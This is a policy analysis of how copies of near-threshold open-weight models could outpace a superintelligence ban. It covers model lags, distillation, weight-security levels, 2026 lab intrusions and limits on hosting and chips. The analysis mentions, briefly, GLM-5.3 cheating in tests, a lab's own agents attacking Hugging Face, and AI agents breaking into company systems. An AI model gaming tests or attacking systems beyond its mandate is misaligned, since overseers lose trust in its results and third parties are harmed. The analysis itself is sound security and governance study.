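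Suppose, for illustration, that the labs' methods are improving two and a half times as fast as the old threefold annual rate. Improvements compound, so the compute needed would fall by a factor of 3^2.5, or nearly 16, each year. If the labs kept that up for three years and their methods became public, the 10^26 FLOP would shrink to about 2.6 × 10^22. Sixteen H100s could then finish in about seven weeks, compared with 18 years if methods had improved at the old rate. A ban that stopped the labs' research at the start would prevent most of this, but a ban imposed three years later would have to cover small clusters that had become dangerous in the meantime, even if nobody had released a new model.

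## How closely open models follow the frontier

All these calculations assume that somebody has the weights of a near-threshold model. Theft aside, a developer has to publish such a model first, so a lot depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Estimates made in 2026 range from about two to ten months, mostly because people tested different things and counted differently.

### Recent estimates

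Epoch AI documents its general estimate in the most detail. Its Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open-weight model then available and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average gap was four months. This test favors open models, because the researchers counted one as caught up if it won in at least 5 percent of random resamplings of the benchmark results. When they required an outright higher score, the gap grew to six months.

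The main source on hacking is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026. AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks and had them attack simulated company networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, then the best open-weight model at hacking, did about as well as closed models released four months before it. On a network attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks.

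Another approach uses METR's data to compare the length of tasks that models can finish. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) takes this approach and estimates that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months. At any given time, the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open ones.

The newest figures are from December. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days between the release of each major open model's weights and the date a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index run by Artificial Analysis. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score. Amazon released Ergo, the strongest American open model, on 1 December, 175 days after a closed model first matched its score.

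Raschka's figures and Epoch AI's are not directly comparable, because Raschka measures the lag on the day an open model is released, while Epoch AI averages it over every day. The lag is shortest on release day and grows until the next open model appears. By 3 December, for example, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, although the model had not changed. The release-day figure is more useful for a ban because it shows when the first copies would exist.

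Researchers disagree about whether the lag is shrinking. AISI measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap in hacking has narrowed. Epoch AI's average lag from January 2023 to October 2025 was three months, slightly less than its figure for 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. *Latest open artifacts (#21)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) reports that CAISI also found the gap widening over time. Mozilla's data instead show it narrowing, with the length of task that open models can finish doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11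 months.

Part of the disagreement may come from the starting date. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek published R1, so comparisons that start then tend to show it widening. But R1's scores may have overstated its usefulness. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding jobs that produce Anthropic's revenue.

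### What Kimi K3 changed

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. It immediately beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding on the ranking site Arena. In Arena's broader text ranking, it placed above Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, and it cost 40 percent less. American officials and companies had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) judged that this lead might have disappeared.

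Government testers reported a different result a week later in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They tested models on 41 real vulnerabilities in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. K3 scored 32 percent overall, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2, but it never reached the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code on the target machine. The best closed models reached it in 20 of the 41 cases on average. In the simulated network attack, K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. K3 finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, which AISI had not seen GLM-5.2 do.

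K3 cut the lag in coding and general ability much more than in hacking. On Raschka's general measure, it was 95 days behind when its weights came out. The lag that matters for a ban depends on the threshold the law sets. If superintelligence means being better than humans at *all* cognitive tasks, a model is probably not near the threshold until its weaker skills are close too, so the longer lags are the better guide. If the worry is that a model can do AI research, the lag in coding may matter more, though none of these estimates directly measures the lag in AI research.

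The same disagreement arose in August with Z.AI's GLM-5.3. In Z.AI's own tests, the model scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a benchmark of finding known security flaws, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). But when Epoch AI combined several hacking benchmarks, the model was only level with closed models from half a year or more earlier, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Both results can be right, since a model can lead on one benchmark and trail on most of the others.

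### Why the true lag may be longer

Developers can train towards the public benchmarks their customers look at, but they can't easily do this with private benchmarks, whose questions are secret. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on nine public benchmarks and eight private ones. Open models trail by roughly four to six months on the public benchmarks and eight to ten on the private ones. Epoch AI's researchers suspect that open developers chase public scores more aggressively than closed developers do, and they warn that their average lag of four months may therefore be too low.

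Some high scores also come from cheating. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that GLM-5.3 broke its instructions in tests by the security company Irregular. There is a smaller bias in the other direction, because AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models it tested and so probably underestimated them slightly.

Unreleased models are the larger complication, because every estimate here measures the lag from when a closed model becomes available outside the company. Developers finish and use their models before that, and some models stay internal or go only to selected customers. If a company keeps a model to itself for *H* months and open developers match it *L* months after its release, open developers are *L* + *H* months behind the real frontier. METR found that Anthropic is improving its models about twice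 as fast as before, so a few months of secrecy may now conceal more progress than they used to.

A longer lag gives governments more time to act before copies spread. But governments may not know they need to act, because a near-threshold model could exist for months inside a company before anyone else hears of it. Companies also have the most reason to hold back their strongest models, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, so *H* might be largest for the models that matter most to a ban.

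### How much of the catching up is distillation

Open developers might stay close to the frontier because they copy closed models by training on their answers, or because they are good at building models. The difference matters for a ban because, if copying is the main reason, closed companies could lengthen the lag by protecting their hosted services, without any government having to restrict open weights. Better protection would change little if skill is the main reason.

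US security agencies took the first position in an advisory of September 2026. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and described which American models each company had targeted and how it had disguised its requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. OpenAI had already told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security.

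Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), published in November, reviews more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. It describes increasingly sophisticated ways of training Chinese models on the output of American ones, a practice called distillation, which could undercut American limits on chip sales to China. One unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. All three have reasons to favor the view they gave, and a review of documents can show that distillation is common but not how much capability it adds.

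The evidence from GLM-5.3 fits both accounts. The research firm SemiAnalysis quotes Z.AI as saying that the model uses the same base as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training." Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) says the simplest explanation is that Z.AI is very good at its work, and notes that the GLM series goes back to 2021. But a developer would also train on another model's answers during post-training, so Z.AI's statement doesn't rule out distillation. It does show how much a skilled team could improve a published model in about two months, and other developers had the same starting point because GLM-5.2's weights were already public.

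The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 was so much weaker at building exploits than at other work. Closed models usually refuse to write attack code, so developers who distill from them plausibly collect few good examples of it. If this is right, distillation spreads the abilities that companies are willing to sell much faster than the ones they block. But GLM-5.3 arrived only a few weeks after K3 and was much better at hacking, so Chinese developers evidently closed much of that gap in some other way.

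Fasano and colleagues found that Z.AI's GLM-5.3 had hacking abilities similar to those of Mythos Preview, whose restricted release left Chinese companies little chance to collect its answers. This doesn't show that Z.AI developed those abilities without learning from closed models. OpenAI began selling access to GPT-5.5 in the month that Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and AISI saw one of its largest jumps in hacking ability in GPT-5.5 too. Z.AI could have learned from GPT-5.5 or from the closed models that followed it.

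### Whether open models would stall if the frontier stopped

A halt to frontier training would leave the closed models already on sale available. Open developers could keep distilling the most recent one, and would have more time to do it thoroughly because no newer model would replace it. So even developers who can only copy would probably get close to the last public frontier before their progress stopped. If that frontier was just below the threshold, they would end up with near-threshold models.

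Skilled developers might surpass the models they copy. Nvidia trained Llama-Nemotron on R1's outputs, and it then outperformed R1 on science questions. That was only one area, and one where a program could check the answers, so it is limited evidence that a model can surpass the one it learned from in other areas.

Open developers could also lose access to the closed models they distill before they finish training their own. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, argued in April that distilled models' abilities may not hold up as American companies get better at detecting and blocking distillation. His argument applies to future models, since blocking new requests doesn't change the weights of models already trained on the responses to earlier ones. Open developers have also kept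 pace for two years while closed companies tried to stop them.

A better test would compare how long open developers take to match the abilities of widely sold models and of models that hardly anyone outside the company could use. If they took much longer to match the restricted models, distillation would look like the main cause of the short lag. The test would need many more cases than Mythos Preview, and companies that hold back models would have to tell independent testers when they first reached each level of ability.

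### Which comes first, the copies or the ban

Start the clock when the frontier first reaches the near-threshold level. An open model matches that level after *L* months. The frontier reaches the threshold itself after *W* months, and a ban takes effect *D* months after that, at month *W* + *D*. Copies are out before the ban if

*L* < *W* + *D*

and they are ahead of it by *W* + *D* − *L* months. With a lag of four to seven months, a *W* of 12 and a *D* of 6, they are out 11 to 14 months before the ban. With a *W* of 3 and a *D* of 0, the ban comes first by one to four months. Other estimates of the lag change the answer:

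| Estimate of the lag | *L* in months | If *W* = 12 and *D* = 6 | If *W* = 3 and *D* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, for Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.1 | Copies first by 16 months | Copies first by 1 month |
| Epoch AI, 2026 average | 4 | Copies first by 14 months | Ban first by 1 month |
| AISI, upper figure | 7 | Copies first by 11 months | Ban first by 4 months |
| Private benchmarks, upper figure | 10 | Copies first by 8 months | Ban first by 7 months |

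In the slow case, copies come first on every estimate of the lag, but in the fast case the result depends on the estimate. If a company kept its near-threshold model secret for six months, each value of *L* would rise by six months. Copies would still come first in the slow case, by two months even on the longest estimate.

Nobody knows *W*. It could be weeks if AI systems take over most AI research, or decades if the last step needs an idea that nobody has had. It also depends partly on how "near-threshold" is defined, since *W* is small by definition if the term covers only models a few weeks' work from the threshold. The table therefore can't give the probability that copies come first, but it does show how fast a government would have to move. If the lag is four months, the ban has to be in force within four months after the first near-threshold model appears, however long the frontier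 takes to reach the threshold.

A ban can prevent superintelligence only if *D* is zero or negative, because otherwise a company crosses the line before the ban takes effect. But even a ban that starts before the threshold is crossed can still come too late to stop the copies. If it starts three months before the frontier would have crossed, with *W* still at 12, it takes effect in month 9, two to five months after copies are out.

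Even if the ban takes effect before near-threshold weights are published, open developers may still lawfully catch up and publish them if it covers only superintelligence. In the fast case with a seven-month lag, they could do so four months after the ban took effect. The timeline is therefore most useful to someone who already accepts precursor controls and wants to know how soon those controls must start.

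Hobbyists would have to wait until models near the threshold could run on consumer hardware. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarizes its August 2025 finding that models small enough for such hardware match the frontier within a year. If that held, a ban in month 18 would arrive at least six months after a home computer could run a near-threshold model. Running a model is much easier than improving it past the threshold, so hobbyists would add more to the number of copies than to the number of dangerous holders.

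### Whether developers will keep publishing

All of this assumes that somebody will publish a near-threshold model, but some companies have become more reluctant to publish their best models. Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, but in April 2026 it offered Muse Spark only as a hosted service, according to Epoch AI's records. The same records list Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus as hosted only, though Alibaba still publishes other Qwen models. Even Z.AI delayed GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to the model by publicly warning about open weights with hacking skills near the state of the art.

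Other developers have moved towards open weights, so there is no general retreat from them at the end of 2026. Z.AI did publish GLM-5.3, under a licence that lets anyone use and modify it. According to Baptista and Chen, it argued that advanced defensive tools should also be available to small security teams and open-source developers, not just a few closed companies. Mozilla records that over six weeks in the summer, a major American laboratory returned to open weights and the US government debated banning them but decided against it. Moonshot AI and Amazon then published their strongest open models in November and December.

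The commercial reasons for publishing may weaken as open models improve. A company that is behind can win users by giving its model away, because few of them would pay full price for a weaker model. A company with the best model gives up much more revenue by publishing it. Moonshot AI already charges for access to K3, and might prefer not to publish a model that beat every American one. China's draft export controls could also change what Chinese companies are willing or able to release. If a ban froze the frontier, followers that had caught up could charge as much as the leaders, but a latecomer would have no better product to offer and might give its model away to get noticed.

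Companies that sell chips or computing power, such as Nvidia and Amazon, have a steadier reason to publish. A model that matches the best closed one is a better advertisement than one that is a year behind. They would still have to weigh this against the risk of blame for misuse and the anger of the AI companies among their largest customers.

Copies can spread even if most companies stop publishing. If Moonshot AI had closed its models before November, the best open model on Raschka's list would have been Amazon's Ergo, and the release-day lag would have been 175 days (nearly six months) instead of 64. With that lag, the ban would come almost three months before the copies in the fast case above, but in the slow case the copies would still be out a year before the ban.

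## Whether developers can keep weights from being stolen

A developer that never publishes a near-threshold model can still have its weights stolen, so the value of limits on publication depends partly on which attackers the developer can keep out. A rule against publishing the weights would achieve little if any determined criminal could steal them, but if only two or three states could, the rule would still keep the model from everyone else.

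### RAND's five security levels

The usual scale for this comes from RAND, an American research institute. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues listed 38 distinct ways of attacking a model's weights and estimated which attackers could manage each one, according to a summary by a co-author's company, Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*. They then defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5). A company at a given level should be able to stop the attackers in that row and in every row above it:

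| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for opportunities | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
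| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Even SL5 does not guarantee that weights are safe from theft. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which turns the top level into requirements for AI data centres, describes security that "could plausibly thwart" such operations. A developer at SL3 would protect a near-threshold model from most criminals, but a state that badly wanted the weights could probably steal them.

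In *Security*, a talk for the research group FAR.AI, the speaker said that no frontier lab publicly states which security level (SL) it has reached. The speaker guessed that most were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on parts of SL4.

The companies' own frameworks mostly describe aims. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted protections meant to stop non-state attackers, and left the most sophisticated state operations out of scope. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 used RAND's scale directly, recommending SL3 for models that greatly speed up AI research and SL4 for models that can fully automate it. These recommendations don't show that the company has reached either level, and both companies' frameworks are older than the models that now matter.

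Some outsiders are much more pessimistic. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a partly redacted report on securing American AI research, calls all the frontier labs "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party has some access inside them. Outsiders can't check this, and the party could have an informant in a lab's office without being close to obtaining the weights. *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology.

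### The leaks of 2023 and 2024

The two best-known leaks of model weights did not involve a break-in at the developer. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted them on the forum 4chan, and within weeks hobbyists were running the smaller versions on laptops. In January 2024 an unfamiliar model appeared on Hugging Face, and the chief executive of the French company Mistral confirmed that it was one of the company's older models, leaked by an employee of an early-access customer.

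In both cases, the developer had already given copies to outsiders, so neither contradicts the finding that nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of weights by December 2025. A company can avoid this risk by giving partners access only through a hosted service, as Z.AI did at first with GLM-5.3.

Neither leak did much lasting damage, partly because better open models soon replaced the leaked ones. If a ban held the best models just below the threshold, no better models would replace a leaked near-threshold model, and it would still be among the best in the world ten years later.

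### The intrusions of 2026

In July 2026 three researchers from the security startup Hacktron broke into OpenAI under its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. They took over employee accounts and reached the company's main code repository. *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude* (Deutscher, 2026) cites sources who said the repository holds OpenAI's "algorithmic secrets". People cited in *3个人+Claude，攻进OpenAI核心代码库* (Zhang 张) said it does not hold weights. The researchers stopped when they realised they might be looking at sensitive data. OpenAI patched the flaws, paid them $6,500, and said its review had found only "limited" reading of code changes and of data about its private repositories.

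The operation took three people about two days. An older Claude model failed to produce a working attack, but Anthropic released a newer one that evening, and it succeeded the next day. This was a smaller effort than SL2 is meant to stop. But Nevo and colleagues measured attackers by people and money, and AI now lets an attacker do much more with both. Joshua Saxe, the technology chief of another security company, told reporters that until last year only a few thousand people had the skill to find flaws like these. Defences that qualified for a given security level in 2024 may therefore qualify only for a lower one now.

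Defenders may also have to replace protections they had considered secure. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #197* that several US agencies issued a joint statement in early December on new advances in cryptography, and that eight companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, joined the government in urging a rapid move to new encryption.

In October the startup Cathedral reported that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems in under 12 hours (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*). They got in through other companies' software. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and internal messages (Crónica Viva, 2026, *agentes de IA de la startup Cathedral acceden a los sistemas internos*). Anthropic said that they did not reach weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. It also said that its monitoring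 had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that Cathedral had exaggerated the implications for national security. Because both companies had reputations to protect, Cathedral had a reason to overstate the intrusion and Anthropic had a reason to understate it.

The third case involved an insider. On 30 September OpenAI found a recorder hidden in a conference room, and on 9 October the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026) identifies the device as a hobbyist's circuit board that sells for $13.99, though OpenAI called it sophisticated. OpenAI said it had "no indications" that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026).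 The Chinese outlet Ifeng reported in November that the engineer had pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors have not disclosed a motive.

There is no public evidence that any of the three cases exposed weights. Hacktron and Cathedral were also demonstrating flaws to the companies. A real thief would have kept going, but it is less clear whether they would have reached the weights, because companies can guard them separately from email and code. The size of the weights also helps defenders. At one byte each, two trillion weights fill two terabytes. If a data centre capped unusual outgoing traffic at one megabyte a second, copying them would take 23 days, which would give defenders time to notice. The cap would be less useful against an insider with the authority to change it.

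The lack of any confirmed theft is only weak evidence that the weights are safe. A thief copies the file and leaves the original unchanged, so a company might never know, as SecurityWeek points out. A company that does know may not tell the public. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* reports that a hacker took details of OpenAI's technology from an internal discussion forum in early 2023. OpenAI told its staff that spring, but the public learned of the breach only in July 2024, from a newspaper.

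### Stolen methods

Both OpenAI cases of 2026 put the company's methods at more risk than its weights, because a repository of algorithmic secrets and a room where executives discuss research can both reveal how the next model works. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) explains why methods are harder to protect. Weights are a single digital object that a company can isolate, but methods are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads, and a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of them. The researchers count 44 ways of attacking them.

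Stolen methods could undermine a ban almost as much as stolen weights. A thief could apply a lab's unpublished methods to a good open-weight model, much as Nous and Nvidia applied reasoning methods to Llama. A security rule that covered only weights would not prevent this.

### The stolen-researcher argument

The intrusions are the starting point for Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*. The post, published on 6 December, is about the race between the two countries, and its argument has five steps:

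1. American labs justify racing by saying that the United States must stay ahead of China.
2. Startups have broken into these labs in a matter of hours, so a capable state could easily steal their secrets.
3. The labs are trying to build a superhuman automated researcher, an AI that does AI research better than people do.
4. If China stole it, the American advantage would vanish at the worst moment, and the labs would have "no lead to burn on safety and alignment".
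5. So the United States should not let its labs push the frontier until they are secure against states.

The second step is only indirectly supported, since the startups reached business systems and code but not weights. Its conclusion is still plausible, because a state could put hundreds of times as many people on the job and work at it for years.

The fourth step needs more care. A theft would erase the lead in models on the day it happened, but not the American lead in computing power. By Cotra's formula, a thief with *k* times less computing power for both AI researchers and their experiments would do research *k* times more slowly. If the original developer then works at a fraction *v* of its full speed, its lead after *t* months, measured in months of full-speed progress, is

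*t* × (*v* − 1/*k*)

If *k* = 5, a value chosen purely for illustration, a developer that kept racing at full speed would be 9.6 months ahead again after a year. If it slowed to a fifth of its speed to work on safety, it would never pull ahead. This supports Harjas's worry about having time to spare for safety. It also shows that a theft is worst for a country that has stopped development. Under a ban, *v* is zero, so the thief would be 2.4 months past the frozen frontier after a year, and further each year after that. Having less computing power would slow the thief but not keep it behind.

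Anthropic has argued that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing the gaps in export controls and stopping distillation attacks. If Harjas is right, one theft could wipe out a lead that took years of such policies to build.

If China stole a model that can do AI research, it might not use it to build a superintelligence, but it would probably use it for something close. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that Chinese lab leaders talk openly about AI that improves itself, and that one company wants its next model to be "fully self-training". In November a Communist Party theory journal warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival, though it didn't call for slowing down. Chinese companies give jacquesthibs the impression that they take human-level AI seriously, but not yet superintelligence. If so,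 they might automate their research without thinking of it as crossing a dangerous line.

The last step is the weakest, because SL5, meaning security against the most capable states, could take years to reach. If American labs stopped alone until then, Chinese developers would probably catch up first, and the United States would have given up a lead that it had only risked losing to theft. A pause that China joined would avoid this problem, but then the lead would matter much less.

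Harjas could reply that a rival who catches up through its own work is no worse than one who steals, and that at least nobody would have built the automated researcher in the meantime. That is a good argument for a halt, but it doesn't depend on theft. The theft argument also gives people who support the race a reason to want strict security before anyone builds such a model. Supporters of a ban want that security for a different reason, so it may be the precursor control with the widest appeal.

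### One secret holder or thousands of public ones

When a state steals model weights, the number of holders usually rises by one. That state has plenty of chips and engineers, and strong reasons to keep the theft secret. A public leak makes the weights available to everyone, including that state. Judged only by the number of holders, a leak is always at least as bad as a theft.

Publicity could reverse this. After a leak, governments would know which model to worry about and could start watching large data centres and pressing one another for inspections. After a secret theft, they might do nothing. Suppose that a state with the weights has a chance *s* of crossing the threshold undetected, and that each of *n* other capable holders has a chance *q*. If the chances are independent, the chance that a leak leads to at least one crossing is

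1 − (1 − *s*)(1 − *q*)^*n*

The table below uses invented numbers, with *s* at 20 percent and *q* at one in a thousand. The last column shows the results if the alarm after a leak halves the state's chance.

| Other capable holders | Secret theft by one state | Leak, and governments do nothing | Leak, and the alarm halves the state's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 21% | 11% |
| 100 | 20% | 28% | 19% |
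| 1,000 | 20% | 71% | 67% |

With these numbers, a secret theft is worse than a leak that raises the alarm if there are fewer than about 118 other capable holders, and the leak is worse if there are more. So the main worry should be spies if only a few organisations could finish a near-threshold model, and leaks if thousands could.

Governments can also negotiate with a state. In September the US Treasury secretary and a Chinese vice premier agreed to hold further talks about a hotline for AI incidents that affect national security. In *Beijing and Washington agree to talk about an AI hotline*, Kahn (2026) thinks such a line could stop an accident from turning into a war but doubts that it would help much to contain an AI that had escaped control. It also wouldn't reveal a theft, because the state that stole the weights would have to report it. Still, a state has leaders, interests and large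 data centres in known places, and it can sign a treaty, which thousands of anonymous downloaders can't do.

Stolen weights can also become public. Criminals might sell them or post them online. A state might guard them less well than the developer did, or share them with companies that later publish a distilled version. SL3 wouldn't stop a determined state, but it is still valuable because it protects against criminals and insiders, the thieves most likely to make weights public. Combined with a rule against publication, it could keep a near-threshold model in the hands of its developer and perhaps a few states. Without that much security, the weights could become public through theft even if the developer followed the rule.

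### What strict security costs

Under a ban, developers would have to guard weights for longer. During a race, a model is worth stealing for perhaps a year before a better one replaces it, but under a long ban it stays valuable throughout. If each of *k* companies has a chance *p* of losing its weights in any year, the chance of at least one theft in *t* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*kt*), again assuming independence. For five companies over ten years, that is 92 percent if *p* is 5 percent, about 40 percent if *p* is 1 percent, and 5 percent if *p* is one in a thousand. If *p* is 1 percent, having one company hold the weights instead of five cuts the chance from about 40 percent to about 10 percent, so keeping a near-threshold model in fewer places could help as much as guarding each place better.

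Security is already taking engineers away from other work. According to Zhang, OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to defence after the Hacktron intrusion and an earlier incident in which its own agents attacked Hugging Face. The earlier incident also shows that companies now have to treat their own models as possible insiders, which RAND's original scale did not spell out. Stricter measures would also slow research, because staff would face more checks and have less access. The SL5 standard is meant to be "productivity-optimised", which suggests that its drafters expect companies to resist rules that aren't.

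If security measures make a developer work 20 percent more slowly than its nearest rival, a four-month lead disappears in 20 months. Few developers will accept that unless their rivals have to take the same measures, so voluntary security will probably fall short of what a ban needs. Companies also have a reason to spend too little on security because much of the harm from a theft would fall on people outside the company.

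A ban would make some security measures easier for companies to accept. If nobody may build the next model, a company won't lose its lead by slowing its research, and fewer people need access to the weights. But the company would still want to sell its best legal model widely, which means running it in many data centres that connect to the outside world. The strictest security level, SL5, calls for a nearly isolated network. A government that wanted SL5 for near-threshold models might have to limit where companies can run them, or pay for the lost business.

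## What can still be controlled once copies are out

The argument for precursor controls assumes that nobody can recall a published model. In July 2026, American officials who wanted to curb Chinese models acknowledged that they could not realistically remove or block copies that companies had downloaded and were running themselves, according to Open Source For You's *Open-Weight AI Leaves Washington Facing A Ban It Cannot Enforce*. By contrast, when the US government restricted two of Anthropic's hosted models in June 2026, the company switched them off worldwide because it could not check every customer's nationality in real time (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

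Even after copies are out, anyone who missed the original release has to find one, and everyone needs hardware to run it. If the law forbids the model, they must also be willing to break the law. Governments can act on all three, but the results depend a lot on whom they want to stop.

### Download sites and cloud companies

MacCarthy wants the US government to ban open models that fail a safety assessment, and argues that such a ban could be enforced. People get weights from platforms like Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from companies like Amazon and Google, and both are subject to American law. He points out that governments outlaw guns and child abuse images even though some people still obtain them. A banned model would end up on the dark web, where few ordinary companies would look for it.

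That would help against hacking or fraud, where fewer users should mean less harm. It would help less with a ban on superintelligence, because a group that secretly wants to build one will have saved a copy beforehand. There may be many copies by then. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B alone had over 3 million monthly downloads from Hugging Face, though one user may download a model many times.

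Download sites also have difficulty finding the models they are supposed to remove. In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper (2025) counted some 7,000 models on Hugging Face that users had explicitly tuned to have no safeguards. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel write in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of them are variants of gpt-oss. A site that deleted a banned model would have to find its altered and renamed descendants too. Researchers have developed ways to reconstruct a family tree of models from the weights alone and to test statistically whether two models were trained independently. A site could use such tests to compare uploads with a list of banned models, but it could not use them to detect copies that people share privately.

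Regulating cloud companies would probably achieve more, because few people own enough hardware to run the largest models. A law could require hosts to refuse banned models and to report customers who rent many chips. This would stop most start-ups and hobbyists, and criminals without their own chips, from running those models. It would not reach organisations that own their chips, or customers of hosts in countries without such a law. MacCarthy acknowledges the gap left by foreign hosts and would close it by cooperating with China. Hosts would also need a way to recognise a banned model under another name. Barnett and colleagues judged in 2025 that software for monitoring what chips are doing lacked even a functional prototype.

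### What sixteen chips can run

Chips need tracking because some holders of the weights have their own hardware. Scher and colleagues would locate existing chips by combining supply-chain records, mandatory reporting, power-consumption data, whistleblowers, intelligence and surprise inspections. They would track new chips from the few factories that make them. Barnett and colleagues rated shipment tracking and data-centre inspections as ready to use, but not chips that report their own location or controls on personal computers. So the tools become less effective as clusters get smaller. The draft treaty does not monitor clusters below 16 H100-equivalents, a limit set to enforce the cap on training.

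A cluster of that size can still run a very large model. To run a model quickly, the chips have to hold all its weights in memory. A trillion weights at half a byte each take 500 GB. An H100 holds 80 GB, so seven of them could store the weights. Sixteen hold 1,280 GB, which leaves 780 GB for the text the model is working on. Someone secretly holding the weights could therefore run a trillion-weight model without coming under monitoring.

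Retraining a model takes far more memory than running it. A common training method stores a correction and several running values alongside each weight, for a total of about 16 bytes per weight. A model with a trillion weights would therefore need about 16,000 GB, the memory of 200 H100 chips. A holder could get by with fewer chips by training a small add-on while leaving the original weights fixed, or by keeping some of the data in slower memory. Sixteen chips would therefore allow modest changes, but a large retraining run would be extremely slow.

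Some real models are already larger than this. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* has 2.8 trillion weights, and its published files come to 1,561 GB, more than sixteen H100s can hold. The chip-rental company Spheron gives 32 H100s as the minimum. However, a user reported on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page that K3 ran on sixteen H200s. The H200 calculates no faster than the H100 but has more memory (141 GB), so a cap based only on computing speed that allows sixteen H100s would also allow sixteen H200s.

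| Chips | H100-equivalents | Total memory | Trillion-weight model (500 GB) | Kimi K3 (1,561 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 H100s | 8 | 640 GB | Fits | Does not fit |
| 16 H100s | 16 | 1,280 GB | Fits | Does not fit |
| 16 H200s | 16 | 2,256 GB | Fits | Fits |
| 32 H100s | 32 | 2,560 GB | Fits | Fits |

AMD (2026) ran K3 on just eight of its MI355X chips. Each is about two and a half times as fast as an H100, so eight of them would exceed the cap. But as manufacturers put more memory on each chip, larger models will fit under the same cap unless regulators limit memory too.

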